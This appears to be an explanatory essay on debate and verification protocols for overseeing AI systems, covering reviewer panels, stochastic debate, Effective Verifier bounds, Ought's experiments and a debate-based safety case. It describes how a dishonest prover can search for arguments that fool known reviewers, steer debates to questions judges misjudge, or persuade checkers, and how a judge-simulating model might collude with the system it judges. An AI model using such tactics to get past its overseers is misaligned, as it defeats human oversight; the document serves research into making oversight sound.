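Suppose instead that a company announces its 77 reviewers in advance, and that each reliably falls for a different random fifth of all arguments. The prover's choice of argument then fully determines the outcome. About two arguments in a billion fool a majority of this panel, so a prover with accurate models of the reviewers will find one after roughly half a billion private attempts. If the company picks the reviewers after receiving the argument, those attempts are useless. The errors are then *fresh*, meaning that they are independent of everything the prover knew when it committed to its argument.

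A company that has to announce its reviewers could appoint more of them. If no argument fools more than a fifth of the population, a panel of about 25,700 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being vulnerable to any of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word arguments. The panel can be this small because the size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of arguments. But appointing more reviewers does not reduce the share of the population that an argument fools.

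Resubmission causes a different problem, because a prover that may try again after a rejection faces a fresh panel each time. If each panel errs with probability one in a million, a prover that submits a million times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Panels of 154 judges bring the risk over all million submissions back below one in a million. This works only if the designer limits the number of submissions in advance, and people would still have to make 154 million judgments.

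Larger panels do not help if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same submission. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that keep producing programs until one passes a set of automatic tests. If the tests miss a bug, rerunning them will not catch it. False passes therefore limited accuracy regardless of the computing budget, and the best number of attempts was often below ten.

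### The noisy oracle problem

A result from 1988 seems to offer protection against much worse noise. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) describe a verifier with limited computing time who consults a trusted expert with unlimited computing power. An adversary can alter the expert's messages in transit. Some fraction of them, possibly small, arrives intact, and the verifier can't tell which ones. The verifier can still settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle.

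A majority vote would fail here, because most of the messages may be lies. Repetition only makes it very likely that at least one answer is genuine. To find out which, the verifier sets the answers against each other. The paper compares this to a court where two lawyers know a case thoroughly and one of them is trying to mislead a judge who has little time.

In the simplest version, the question is which player would win a board game if both played perfectly. When two advisers disagree, the verifier has them play the game, each moving for the side it predicted would win. The honest adviser wins because it chose the winning side and plays perfectly. This closely resembles the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed thirty years later.

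In this model, the oracle is the expert, and the noise affects its messages. The problem's name can mislead readers who think of the human as the oracle. The verifier updates the board after each move, detects illegal moves and determines who has won, all without error. In AI oversight, a person has to do at least part of that work, and she may declare the liar the winner if she misreads the final position. The theorem doesn't cover a judge who makes mistakes, however much corruption it allows in the messages.

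### Debate with a human whose answers vary

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, the noise is in the human's answers, though their simplest protocol has none. In that protocol, debater A writes out every step of a long computation, including a prediction of each human answer. Debater B points to one step it claims is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

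Majority voting extends this protocol easily if at least 80 per cent of people agree on every question. A predicts the majority answers, B disputes one, and the verifier asks 77 randomly chosen people the disputed question. The chance that the wrong side wins the debate is below one in a million, however long the computation is.

Some questions have no clear majority. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students that leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. For a borderline study, perhaps half or three quarters of experts would call the flaw clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as asking a randomly chosen person, so each question has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer.

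The computation's verdict is then also random. The computation accepts a true claim with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3. The debate about it uses the digit-by-digit protocol that Holland and colleagues' steering debater exploits. A states a probability for each digit, and the last digit is the verdict unless B aborts the debate to dispute one of these probabilities. For the borderline study, A might state a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw.

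To turn a probability into a digit, A and B each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5. If either debater chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other does. A writes a 1 if the result is no larger than the stated probability, and a 0 otherwise.

An honest B estimates each probability itself and aborts if A's estimate differs from its own by at least 1/(2d), where d sets the precision. The verifier then collects r human answers to the disputed question. A loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from A's stated probability by at least 1/(4d), and wins otherwise.

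B can't win by raising frivolous objections, because A normally wins after a false alarm. A can't gain much by misstating probabilities either, because B can abort over a large misstatement, and d is large enough that small ones hardly affect the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if A is honest and its claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. If the claim is false and B is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at most 2/5, whatever A does. Most of that 2/5 comes from the computation itself, which may accept a false claim with probability up to 1/3. The debate adds the remaining 1/15, which covers small misstatements and unlucky samples. The debaters must be able to predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be able to do this.

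Irving (2023) remarked in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, an online discussion of the theorem, that the success probabilities only need to be above one half. Repetition can then widen the gap, as in other proof systems.

The number of human answers doesn't depend on the length of the computation. It grows with K², where K measures how strongly the verdict reacts to small changes in the answers. The proof uses d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × ln 100. For K = 1, this gives d = 150 and

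r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The verifier would have to ask some 20 million people one question about one caffeine study. It would need that many because it has to tell a probability of 75 per cent from 75.2 per cent, and halving a poll's margin of error takes four times as many respondents. Running 691 debates to bring the error below one in a million could take nearly 14 billion answers.

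These figures come from a proof that was not optimized to keep them small. Replacing the paper's bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which is tighter, would reduce 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. That version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those instead. By the theorem, the number of human answers stays fixed as the computation grows, but with the paper's constants, the protocol saves human effort only if the full computation would need more than 20 million answers.

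### The Lipschitz condition

The number K comes from a condition on the computation, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Let O be the probabilities with which people answer "yes" to each possible question, and let O′ be any other set of probabilities. A computation M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every input,

|P(M accepts using O) − P(M accepts using O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between O and O′ on any single question.

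Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of combining many people's answers. Suppose a thousand people each answer a yes-or-no question, and the computation accepts with a probability equal to the share who say yes. If everyone's probability of saying yes moves by 0.001, the chance of acceptance moves by at most 0.001, so K is about 1. Now suppose the computation instead accepts if the number of yeses is odd. If each person has a 0.001 probability of answering wrongly, the verdict is wrong 43 per cent of the time. Here K is about 1,000, and the formula for r gives a million times as many human answers as in the first case.

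In general, the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. This rules out some natural tasks. If a contract passes only when people approve all of its thousand clauses, small chances of rejection add up across the clauses, and K can again be about 1,000. The protocol with 77 people takes far less work for such a contract, provided every clause has a clear majority for or against it.

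The condition also gives a much weaker guarantee for one large error than for many small ones. Let O be people's actual answers and O′ the correct ones. If people are wrong 0.1 per cent of the time on every question, D is 0.001, and with K = 1 the chance of acceptance changes by less than 0.001. If they always answer one question wrongly and all the others correctly, D is 1, and the inequality guarantees only that this chance changes by less than 1, which rules out almost nothing.

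That single question might be irrelevant to the verdict or might decide it. In the thousand-person example, one person who always gives the wrong answer changes the chance of acceptance by only 0.001, but D is still 1 because it depends only on the question with the largest difference. The Lipschitz condition therefore can't show that the verdict is safe, even when it is.

### When most people are wrong

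Majority voting makes the more common judgment more likely to prevail, even when it is wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of people misjudge a certain argument. A panel of 77 people picked at random is then wrong about 96 per cent of the time. A panel of 691 is right less than once in a million times, by the same calculation that made 691 people with a 40 per cent error rate almost infallible. Agreement within the panel doesn't reveal the error, since a large panel that shares a mistake is as consistent as one that is right.

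Average accuracy can improve while this happens. Suppose that, out of a hundred questions, there are ninety-five that people misjudge 10 per cent of the time and five that they misjudge 60 per cent of the time. A single judge is wrong on 12.5 per cent of the questions on average. Panels of 691 are wrong on only 5 per cent, but they are wrong on the same five questions almost every time. A prover that can steer the debate to one of those five does better against the panel than against a single judge.

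The stochastic debate protocol has the same weakness. Suppose a study of caffeine is sound, but nine raters in ten see a flaw in it because its conclusion surprises them. If A correctly states that the study has no clear flaw and gives "flawed" a low probability, B can abort, and the sample will contradict A's estimate. To pass the check, A has to state a probability close to 0.9. The protocol therefore rewards A for predicting what people will say, whether or not they are right.

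*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested voting with language models by having a model attempt the same mathematics problems many times and taking its most common answer to each. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 attempts. Further attempts still produced new correct solutions, until over 95 per cent of the problems had at least one, but on some problems the model was right in 1 per cent of its attempts or fewer, and a vote rarely selects an answer that rare. How often human judges share mistakes in this way has to be measured.

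Asking a different question can sometimes correct an error that stays the same when a question is repeated. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, studied how to sort a list when each comparison of two items has a small probability of being wrong and repeating it always gives the same result. No algorithm can reliably recover the exact order. But comparing each of the two items with others gives more evidence about their order, and the paper's algorithm uses this to place every item close to its true position. The distance from the true position grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better.

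A human judge who always misreads one clause might similarly get related questions about that clause right. This depends on her errors being independent across questions, even though they are fixed for each question. If she misreads the clause because she trusts its author, she will probably get the related questions wrong too. Independence is also hard to check. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that a 2025 debate protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras takes majority votes over supposedly independent pieces of evidence, though its designers acknowledge that no query to their oracles can confirm the independence.

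In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that their stochastic model only partly addresses human fallibility, and asked whether debate could work with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. They suggested two versions of the problem. In one, the wrong answers fall on a random subset of questions, regardless of what the debate is about. In the other, they fall on an arbitrary subset of limited size, which could include the questions the verdict depends on. Later work on this problem looks for computations whose verdict would stay the same despite a few wrong answers, wherever they fall.

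## The view that human error can be bounded one check at a time

An overseer can accept that a judge will make some mistakes and give each judgment less weight, rather than repeat a question until the mistakes average out. Zhang and colleagues take this approach. Their verifier is a human, and they treat each check she completes as weaker evidence the more often she might get it wrong.

They call a person whose errors stay within known limits an Effective Verifier. Zhang and Sedoc (2025) used the term earlier in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, but their guarantees assumed an idealised person and independent rounds. The 2026 version drops both assumptions.

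### How the protocol works

In the conference example, the organiser spot-checks a schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. The schedule and the records stay fixed during the review, and a revised schedule starts a new review. Before the dialogue begins, she lists every requirement and sets δ, the highest probability she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She then keeps a running score.

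1. The score starts at 1.
2. In each round, she draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim at once.
4. If it passes, she multiplies the score by a fixed factor greater than 1.
5. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 0.05.
6. If she has not accepted after T rounds, she rejects. The budget T stands for her limited attention and for fatigue.

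She may also ask the model to explain an entry, which uses a round but leaves the score unchanged. She can follow up on suspicious entries, as long as she still draws at random with a fixed probability and the model can't tell which kind of question it is answering. Every pass then raises the score by the same small amount, because only the random draws have a known chance of exposing a conflict.

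The factor in step 4 depends on two numbers. Let q be an upper bound on the probability that a check passes a false claim when the organiser carries it out correctly. Let c be a lower bound on the probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim is sure to fail when she makes no mistake and the check is one that exposes the falsehood, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most

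q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄. The formula assumes the worst about her mistakes, namely that every botched check ends in a pass.

### The two guarantees

The soundness theorem states that if the claim is false, the organiser accepts it with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model follows.

The proof treats the checks as a series of bets. Suppose the organiser starts with £1 and in every round bets all her money that the check will pass. A win multiplies her money by 1/q̄, which would be fair odds if the chance of a pass were exactly q̄. For a false claim the chance is q̄ or less, so her expected money after the next round is never more than she has now. If she had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, she could stop there and her expected money would exceed the £1 she started with, which is impossible when every bet is fair or unfavourable.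 Her money over the rounds is called a supermartingale, and the limit on the chance that it ever reaches a given value is Ville's inequality.

The argument assumes that the odds in each round are fair or worse given everything that has happened so far, but not that the rounds are independent. The model can therefore adapt its answers to earlier rounds without weakening the bound.

The completeness theorem uses a third number, a, which is a lower bound on the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If the score can reach 1/δ in K passes, and K is within the budget, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. (If a and c vary from round to round, the bound is the product of their values.) This holds because if every answer is adequate and every check is correct, every check passes and the score reaches 1/δ. The bound counts only this case, so it treats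 every incorrect check as a rejection.

### A schedule with one conflict

Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one of them. A random draw picks that requirement one time in 20, so q is 0.95. Let c be 0.9 and δ be 0.05, and assume the model always answers adequately. The table compares this with a task where each check exposes a false claim half the time.

| | Check exposes a false claim 1 time in 20 | Check exposes a false claim 1 time in 2 |
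|---|---|---|
| q | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| q̄ | 0.955 | 0.55 |
| Passes needed for a score of 20 | 66 | 6 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | 0.1% | 53% |

In both cases, a false claim gets through at most 5 per cent of the time. But to be sure of accepting a good schedule, the organiser has to complete 66 checks without a mistake, and the chance of that is 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.001. Her errors therefore preserve soundness but drastically reduce completeness. This combination is easy to achieve, since a reviewer who rejects everything has perfect soundness and no completeness.

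Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, a ten-session conference with 100 requirements. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passes even if every round is a random draw. If she draws at random in only one round in five and follows her own suspicions in the rest, she needs 1,663 passes. With a budget of 20 rounds, she rejects every schedule, good or bad.

The 0.1 per cent is a guaranteed minimum, not a prediction of how often the organiser accepts a good schedule. She may misread a time and still record a pass. If only one faulty check in ten makes a good entry look bad, she accepts a good schedule about 52 per cent of the time.

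Low completeness can also undermine soundness in practice. An organiser who needs a schedule will keep submitting after a rejection, but the theorem covers only a single review. With δ at 0.05, the bound allows a better than even chance that a bad schedule is accepted at least once in 14 reviews.

Much of the collapse comes from rejecting at the first failed check. Suppose instead that a colleague repeats each failed check, and the organiser rejects only if both people find a conflict. Real conflicts are now missed more often, because both people have to notice them, so the score needs 73 passes instead of 66. But a good schedule fails a check only if both people get it wrong, which happens at most one time in 100. This raises the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule from 0.1 to 48 per cent. Requiring three people to agree raises it to 92 per cent, with 81 passes. The calculation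 assumes that each colleague is right at least 90 per cent of the time even when the people before her were wrong. As with majority voting, that assumption fails if they all misread the same entry.

Random draws are a poor way to search for a single violation. Even a perfect reviewer needs 59 passes to reach a score of 20, although she could settle the matter by checking each of the 20 requirements once. In general, searching for one violation in a list of J requirements takes about 3J random draws at this level of confidence. The method saves work only if a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks.

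Some mathematical claims have this property. Suppose a model gives matrix C as the product of matrices A and B, each a 20-by-20 table of numbers. If one of the 400 entries in C is wrong, checking a random entry finds it one time in 400. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much better check in 1977. The verifier tosses a coin for each column to decide whether to include it, adds up the chosen columns of C, and compares the total with A multiplied by the sum of the same columns of B. The totals disagree if the wrong entry's column is among those chosen, which happens half the time. If several entries are wrong, their errors can partly cancel, but the check still detects that C is wrong with probability at least one half. Nobody has an equivalent way to make half of the possible questions about a schedule or a legal argument reveal a single flaw in it.

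### When small checks beat one large one

More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the completeness target sets a maximum. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.2, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 in each round as the reviewer tires. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 keeps false acceptances below 10 per cent and accepts at least 80 per cent of true claims. For the schedule with 20 requirements, the minimum is above the maximum, so no number of checks meets both targets.

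A reviewer could also check the whole claim at once instead of sampling. Then q = 0, but she still accepts a false claim with probability up to 1 − c, and c may be low because the check is long. Several small checks can do better because the bounds on their false-pass probabilities multiply.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two designs on the matrix claim, allowing the reviewer the same total effort for each. They aim to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones.

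| Design | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, and only just. Four would let through up to 6.5 per cent of false claims, and six would push the guarantee for true claims below 90 per cent. Each small check must also be more reliable than the large one, with c at about 98.9 per cent instead of 95, because a true claim must pass all five.

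The comparison depends on how c varies with the difficulty of a check. In the paper's model,

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r).

Here ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The factor f rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise. When the reviewer has to get several checks right, their loads add up. Splitting a fixed budget of effort also leaves less for each check, which never increases f. So she is more likely to get all the small checks right than the large one only if their combined load is sufficiently lower. In the matrix example, the small checks have a combined load of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the direct multiplication.

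Those loads are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. If the direct multiplication had a load of 0.10 instead, it would meet both targets on its own. Splitting the work might also have no advantage for a more expert reviewer, because a high load affects her less. The result gives conditions under which decomposition helps, but it doesn't show how many real tasks meet them.

### Whether the bound on human error can hold against any prover

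The soundness theorem requires the bound c to hold after every possible dialogue, given the particular answer the model has just written. Zhang and colleagues make clear that this requirement covers a model that gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes the check harder. They also warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for such a bound.

This excludes successful persuasion by definition. Joan always falls for certain arguments, so c = 0 for her whenever a model uses one of them. Any bound that covers her must therefore be 0, which makes q̄ equal to 1, so her passes multiply the score by 1 and leave it unchanged. If a model can talk an organiser into passing a bad entry a third of the time, c was never 0.9 for her and the theorem doesn't apply. The pessimist's question about whether people can be argued into accepting falsehoods is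 still open, but it is now a question about how large c is.

Habitual mistakes cause the same problem, even without persuasion. The organiser might always miss clashes between sessions on either side of midnight, however accurately she compares other times.

The bound is most plausible when the check doesn't depend on the model's words. Comparing two times comes close to this, because the model only points to entries, and the organiser can look them up in the original records and ignore whatever else it wrote. She could also use a tool that displays the entries side by side, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a way to raise c. For a computer-checked proof, she only has to run the program and read the result, so c could be very close to 1.

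These tasks also need the reviewer's judgment least. If software can compare the times or check the proof, it might as well do the whole review. A person is often left to judge whether the formal statement captures what the user wanted to know, and a correct check of the formal statement doesn't bound the error in that judgment. People propose human oversight for tasks such as deciding whether a source supports a sentence or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In those tasks the reviewer has to engage with the model's argument because she is checking the argument itself.

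### Ought's experiments with single steps

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could do this kind of checking one step at a time. In each trial, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a small argument tree, in which sub-claims supported the main claim and quotations supported the sub-claims. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

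Each judge saw one step, but not the review, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was given the evidence shown. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree looked valid, much as the organiser rejects a schedule after one failed check. They analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments in all.

People disagreed widely about the same step. Most average estimates were above 50 per cent, even for claims the experts had written to be false, so averaging over more people would not have removed the bias towards acceptance.

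The verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. When the rule gave the most sceptical judge of each step something close to a veto, the two-level trees led to accepting 1 of 25 false claims and 10 of 24 true ones. A more moderate rule led to accepting 9 false claims and 12 true ones. The stricter rule is another case of good soundness and poor completeness, but the researchers chose it after seeing the data, so its low rate of false acceptances may not hold on new trees.

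In eight of the nine false acceptances under the moderate rule, judges failed to notice that something was missing. The main claim in one tree was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None established that he was excited because of the politics, and in fact he was excited by the film's artistic take on history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not state that the evidence was missing.

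In another tree, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations came from a reviewer who called the activists "kids" and "brats" but meant that they were immature adults. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, this is a failure of q and not of c, because a judge who saw only those words could carry out the check correctly and still accept the false claim. The missing evidence in the Chinese example looks more like a failure of c, since a careful judge could have noticed the gap.

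Ought listed many weaknesses in the study. The experts who wrote the claims also built the trees, the instructions may have been unclear, and judges sometimes saw more than one step of the same tree. Better training and simpler steps might reduce the disagreement. But the experts were employees working with short quotations, and they had not practised on the judges or searched for the wording most likely to mislead them. A bound on c would have to hold against a prover that had done both.

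### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which one language model challenges another, but ran no experiment with human reviewers. The simulations used Prover-Verifier Deliberation, a method from the companion paper *Trust but Verify*. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five sub-claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds weakest, for up to 12 turns. Because the prover may change its answer during the exchange, the researchers measured how often the verifier accepted the original one.

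They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
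| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance is a useful sign that an answer is right for the Claude and GPT pairs. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes to tell. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. *Trust but Verify* suggests that a verifier challenges answers it only vaguely recognises and accepts those it can't evaluate at all. Even on GPQA Diamond, it is uncertain how reliable acceptance is. For Sonnet and Haiku, the companion paper reports that 84.2 per cent of accepted answers were correct, while the later paper reports 93.5 per cent.

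The number of times the verifier challenged the prover also mattered. *Trust but Verify* kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover but replaced Flash-Lite with the stronger GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier, in a version that allowed repeated attempts. The average number of challenge rounds rose from 1.9 to 14.3, and the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers grew from 6.6 to 17.3 percentage points. When a single model acted as both prover and verifier in one response, it accepted its own answer every time unless the instructions required at least one challenge.

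The companion paper assumes that the prover is honest, so Zhang and colleagues added a test with a dishonest one. They told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it on 12 of the 198 questions. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers, though the difference could be chance. Sonnet had one attempt per question and no training against Haiku, so these rates don't limit how often a better strategy could succeed.

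None of these figures is an estimate of c for people. The verifier in the simulations is a model that chooses its own challenges and decides when to accept. It doesn't draw requirements at random, carry out a prescribed check or keep score, so nobody can tell whether a wrong acceptance came from a weak question or an error in the check. A model also doesn't tire as a person does or have to answer for its decision.

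Zhang and colleagues propose a human study that would record each check and compare three designs under the same total budget: one complete check, small checks with the evidence laid out in advance, and small checks with evidence supplied on request. The study would show whether people make fewer mistakes on smaller checks, and whether dialogue adds anything when the evidence is already well organised. To estimate c, the researchers would also need provers that try to cause mistakes in the checks.

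## The view that a debate need only match full human deliberation

Zhang and colleagues need a limit on how often a person goes wrong in a single check, whatever the AI system writes. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the chief scientist of UK AISI, and the institute's alignment team instead imagine a procedure that consults people so thoroughly that its answer would be trustworthy. They require only that a debate reach the same answer with much less work. Human error then matters mainly because it could make the thorough procedure unsafe.

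### A shortcut to the answer of M(H)

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The procedure, M, breaks a claim into sub-claims in every possible way, does the same to each sub-claim, works through every argument and counterargument, and puts the question at the end of every branch to human judges, H. The verdict is M(H).

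Nobody could run M in full. If every claim split into ten sub-claims, six levels of splitting would produce a million final questions. At five minutes each, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to answer them. A recursive debate instead follows a single branch. The debaters choose which sub-claim to dispute at each level, and after six choices a judge spends five minutes on the small question at the end, called a leaf judgment. Good debaters foresee where each choice leads, so the result is evidence of who would have won if the judges had considered every branch. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game is evidence of who the better player is.

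In an online comment, Irving divides the safety of such a scheme into two questions. The first is whether M(H) is safe, even after small disturbances. The second is whether training AI systems to debate produces something close enough to M(H) to fall within those disturbances. Theorists can study how closely the debate matches M(H) without a list of correct answers, because they are comparing two procedures. A developer who gives the judges better tools improves M(H) without having to redo the proof.

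Matching M(H) doesn't protect against persuasion, though, because M includes manipulative arguments as well as honest ones. A debate that reproduces M(H) perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. Irving's own example is AI safety research. Many organisations plan to use debate or similar methods to oversee AI systems that do this research, and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If all the judges share that optimism, M(H) may approve schemes that don't work.

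Nobody has shown that a realistic debate would match M(H) either. A debater can win with a long, muddled argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate, although the full procedure would have exposed the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol meant to make this a losing strategy, but it requires that small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims not alter the verdict. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods of this kind work for superintelligent systems. He co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to prove that training by debate leads to a low rate of unsafe behaviour, under assumptions that real training may not strictly meet.

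### The premise of good human input

In the safety case, a model that simulates human judges decides who wins each debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore need limits on both people's systematic error about the world and the simulator's systematic error about people. If people always misjudge 2 per cent of the questions and the simulator differs from people on another 3 per cent, up to 5 per cent of the answers used in training could be wrong. Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside because they expect these to average out during training.

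They suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about people. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but a good record there might not carry over to questions that nobody can settle by proof. For those questions, researchers could test for known biases, but they would miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be. A separate worry is that the simulator might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. Tests might show that it can't do this, but that argument may fail for a very capable simulator.

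Buhl and colleagues narrow the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgments. They expect less moral and emotional bias in technical questions about AI research, but still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. They consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and do not think anyone could currently make a strong argument from their sketch.

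M(H) can be wrong even if every leaf judgment is right. Suppose an agent argues that a training method is "robust". In one branch the word means that the method works when someone repeats the experiment, and in another it means that the method works on new kinds of data. Each judge sees only one branch and correctly approves its claims, so nobody notices that the meaning has changed. Some debate protocols let a debater expose the change by questioning the opponent about earlier claims, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, does not.

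They also allow for some errors getting through. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. They assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, and argue that a few bad actions in this setting still could not cause a disaster. In the online version of the sketch, UK AISI also hopes that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes would be more severe.

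The company would use the paper only if the judges in several separate debates all found in the paper's favour. As with majority voting, this adds little protection if the judges share a bias towards it.

### When one leaf decides the debate

Suppose a claim is true only if all eight of its sub-claims are true. Alice defends the claim. Bob halves the list three times, each time keeping the half he disputes, which leaves one sub-claim for the judge. The table compares this debate with a full procedure in which the judge answers all eight questions once. In the last two rows, the judge makes only the mistake described.

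| | Full procedure accepts the claim | Debate accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, judge errs at random 10% of the time | 43% | 90% |
| False claim with one false sub-claim, judge errs at random 10% of the time | 5% | 10% |
| True claim, judge always rejects one true sub-claim | 0% | 0% |
| False claim, judge always accepts the false sub-claim | 100% | 100% |

With random errors, the debate accepts false claims twice as often as the full procedure, but it also accepts true claims twice as often, because Bob gets one chance to benefit from a mistake instead of eight. Asking several people the last question would reduce both kinds of wrong verdict. With errors that recur every time, the debate does exactly as badly as the full procedure. It matches M(H), as the theory requires, but a judge who is right about seven of the eight sub-claims still gets the verdict wrong.

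Longer arguments are more likely to contain such errors. Suppose people always misjudge one question in a thousand, and these questions are scattered at random. An argument with eight leaves has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and an argument with 1,024 leaves has a 64 per cent chance. Twenty halvings produce about a million leaves, of which people misjudge about a thousand. Bob only has to find one of these to defeat a true claim, just as he could steer the prime-counting debate to 341. When Alice defends a false claim, she can win if the flaw in her argument falls on a question that people misjudge.

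### How few bits the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, counting both the input and the debate transcript, to decide a question correctly when the honest debater plays well.

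Their main construction represents a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by a simple rule. For example, an AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. If there are s gates, the pointer takes log₂ s bits, so the verifier reads

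log₂ s + 3

bits in all. For a million gates, that is about 23. Alice has to write a million values, so the saving is entirely in the judge's time.

The verifier of a longer debate is itself a computation, so the debaters can argue about its circuit in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem, but this is a minimum for problems in which every input bit can matter. If checking the debate takes a circuit with a trillion gates, their construction still uses only about 43 bits.

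The proof assumes that the verifier reads every bit correctly. A human judge might misread some of the 23 bits. If Alice has hidden a single wrong gate among a million and the judge misreads any of the pointer's 20 bits, the judge inspects another gate, finds nothing wrong and accepts a false claim. The judge could also miss the error by misreading the wrong gate's value. When Alice is honest, all her gates are correct, so a misread pointer does no harm, and she can lose the debate only if the judge misreads one of the last three bits. A judge who misreads one bit in a hundred at random would accept the false claim at least about 18 per cent of the time, but reject a true one at most 3 per cent of the time.

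These misreadings are easy to prevent. A program could follow the pointer for her, or she could read each bit three times and take the majority, which lowers the chance of any misreading among the 23 bits from 21 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Errors are much harder to prevent at a gate that stands for a human judgment, such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion, because repeating the judgment doesn't correct a shared bias.

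Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave questions about human values as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to have people answer few questions, and its basic model represents human judgment as a function that gives one fixed answer to each question.

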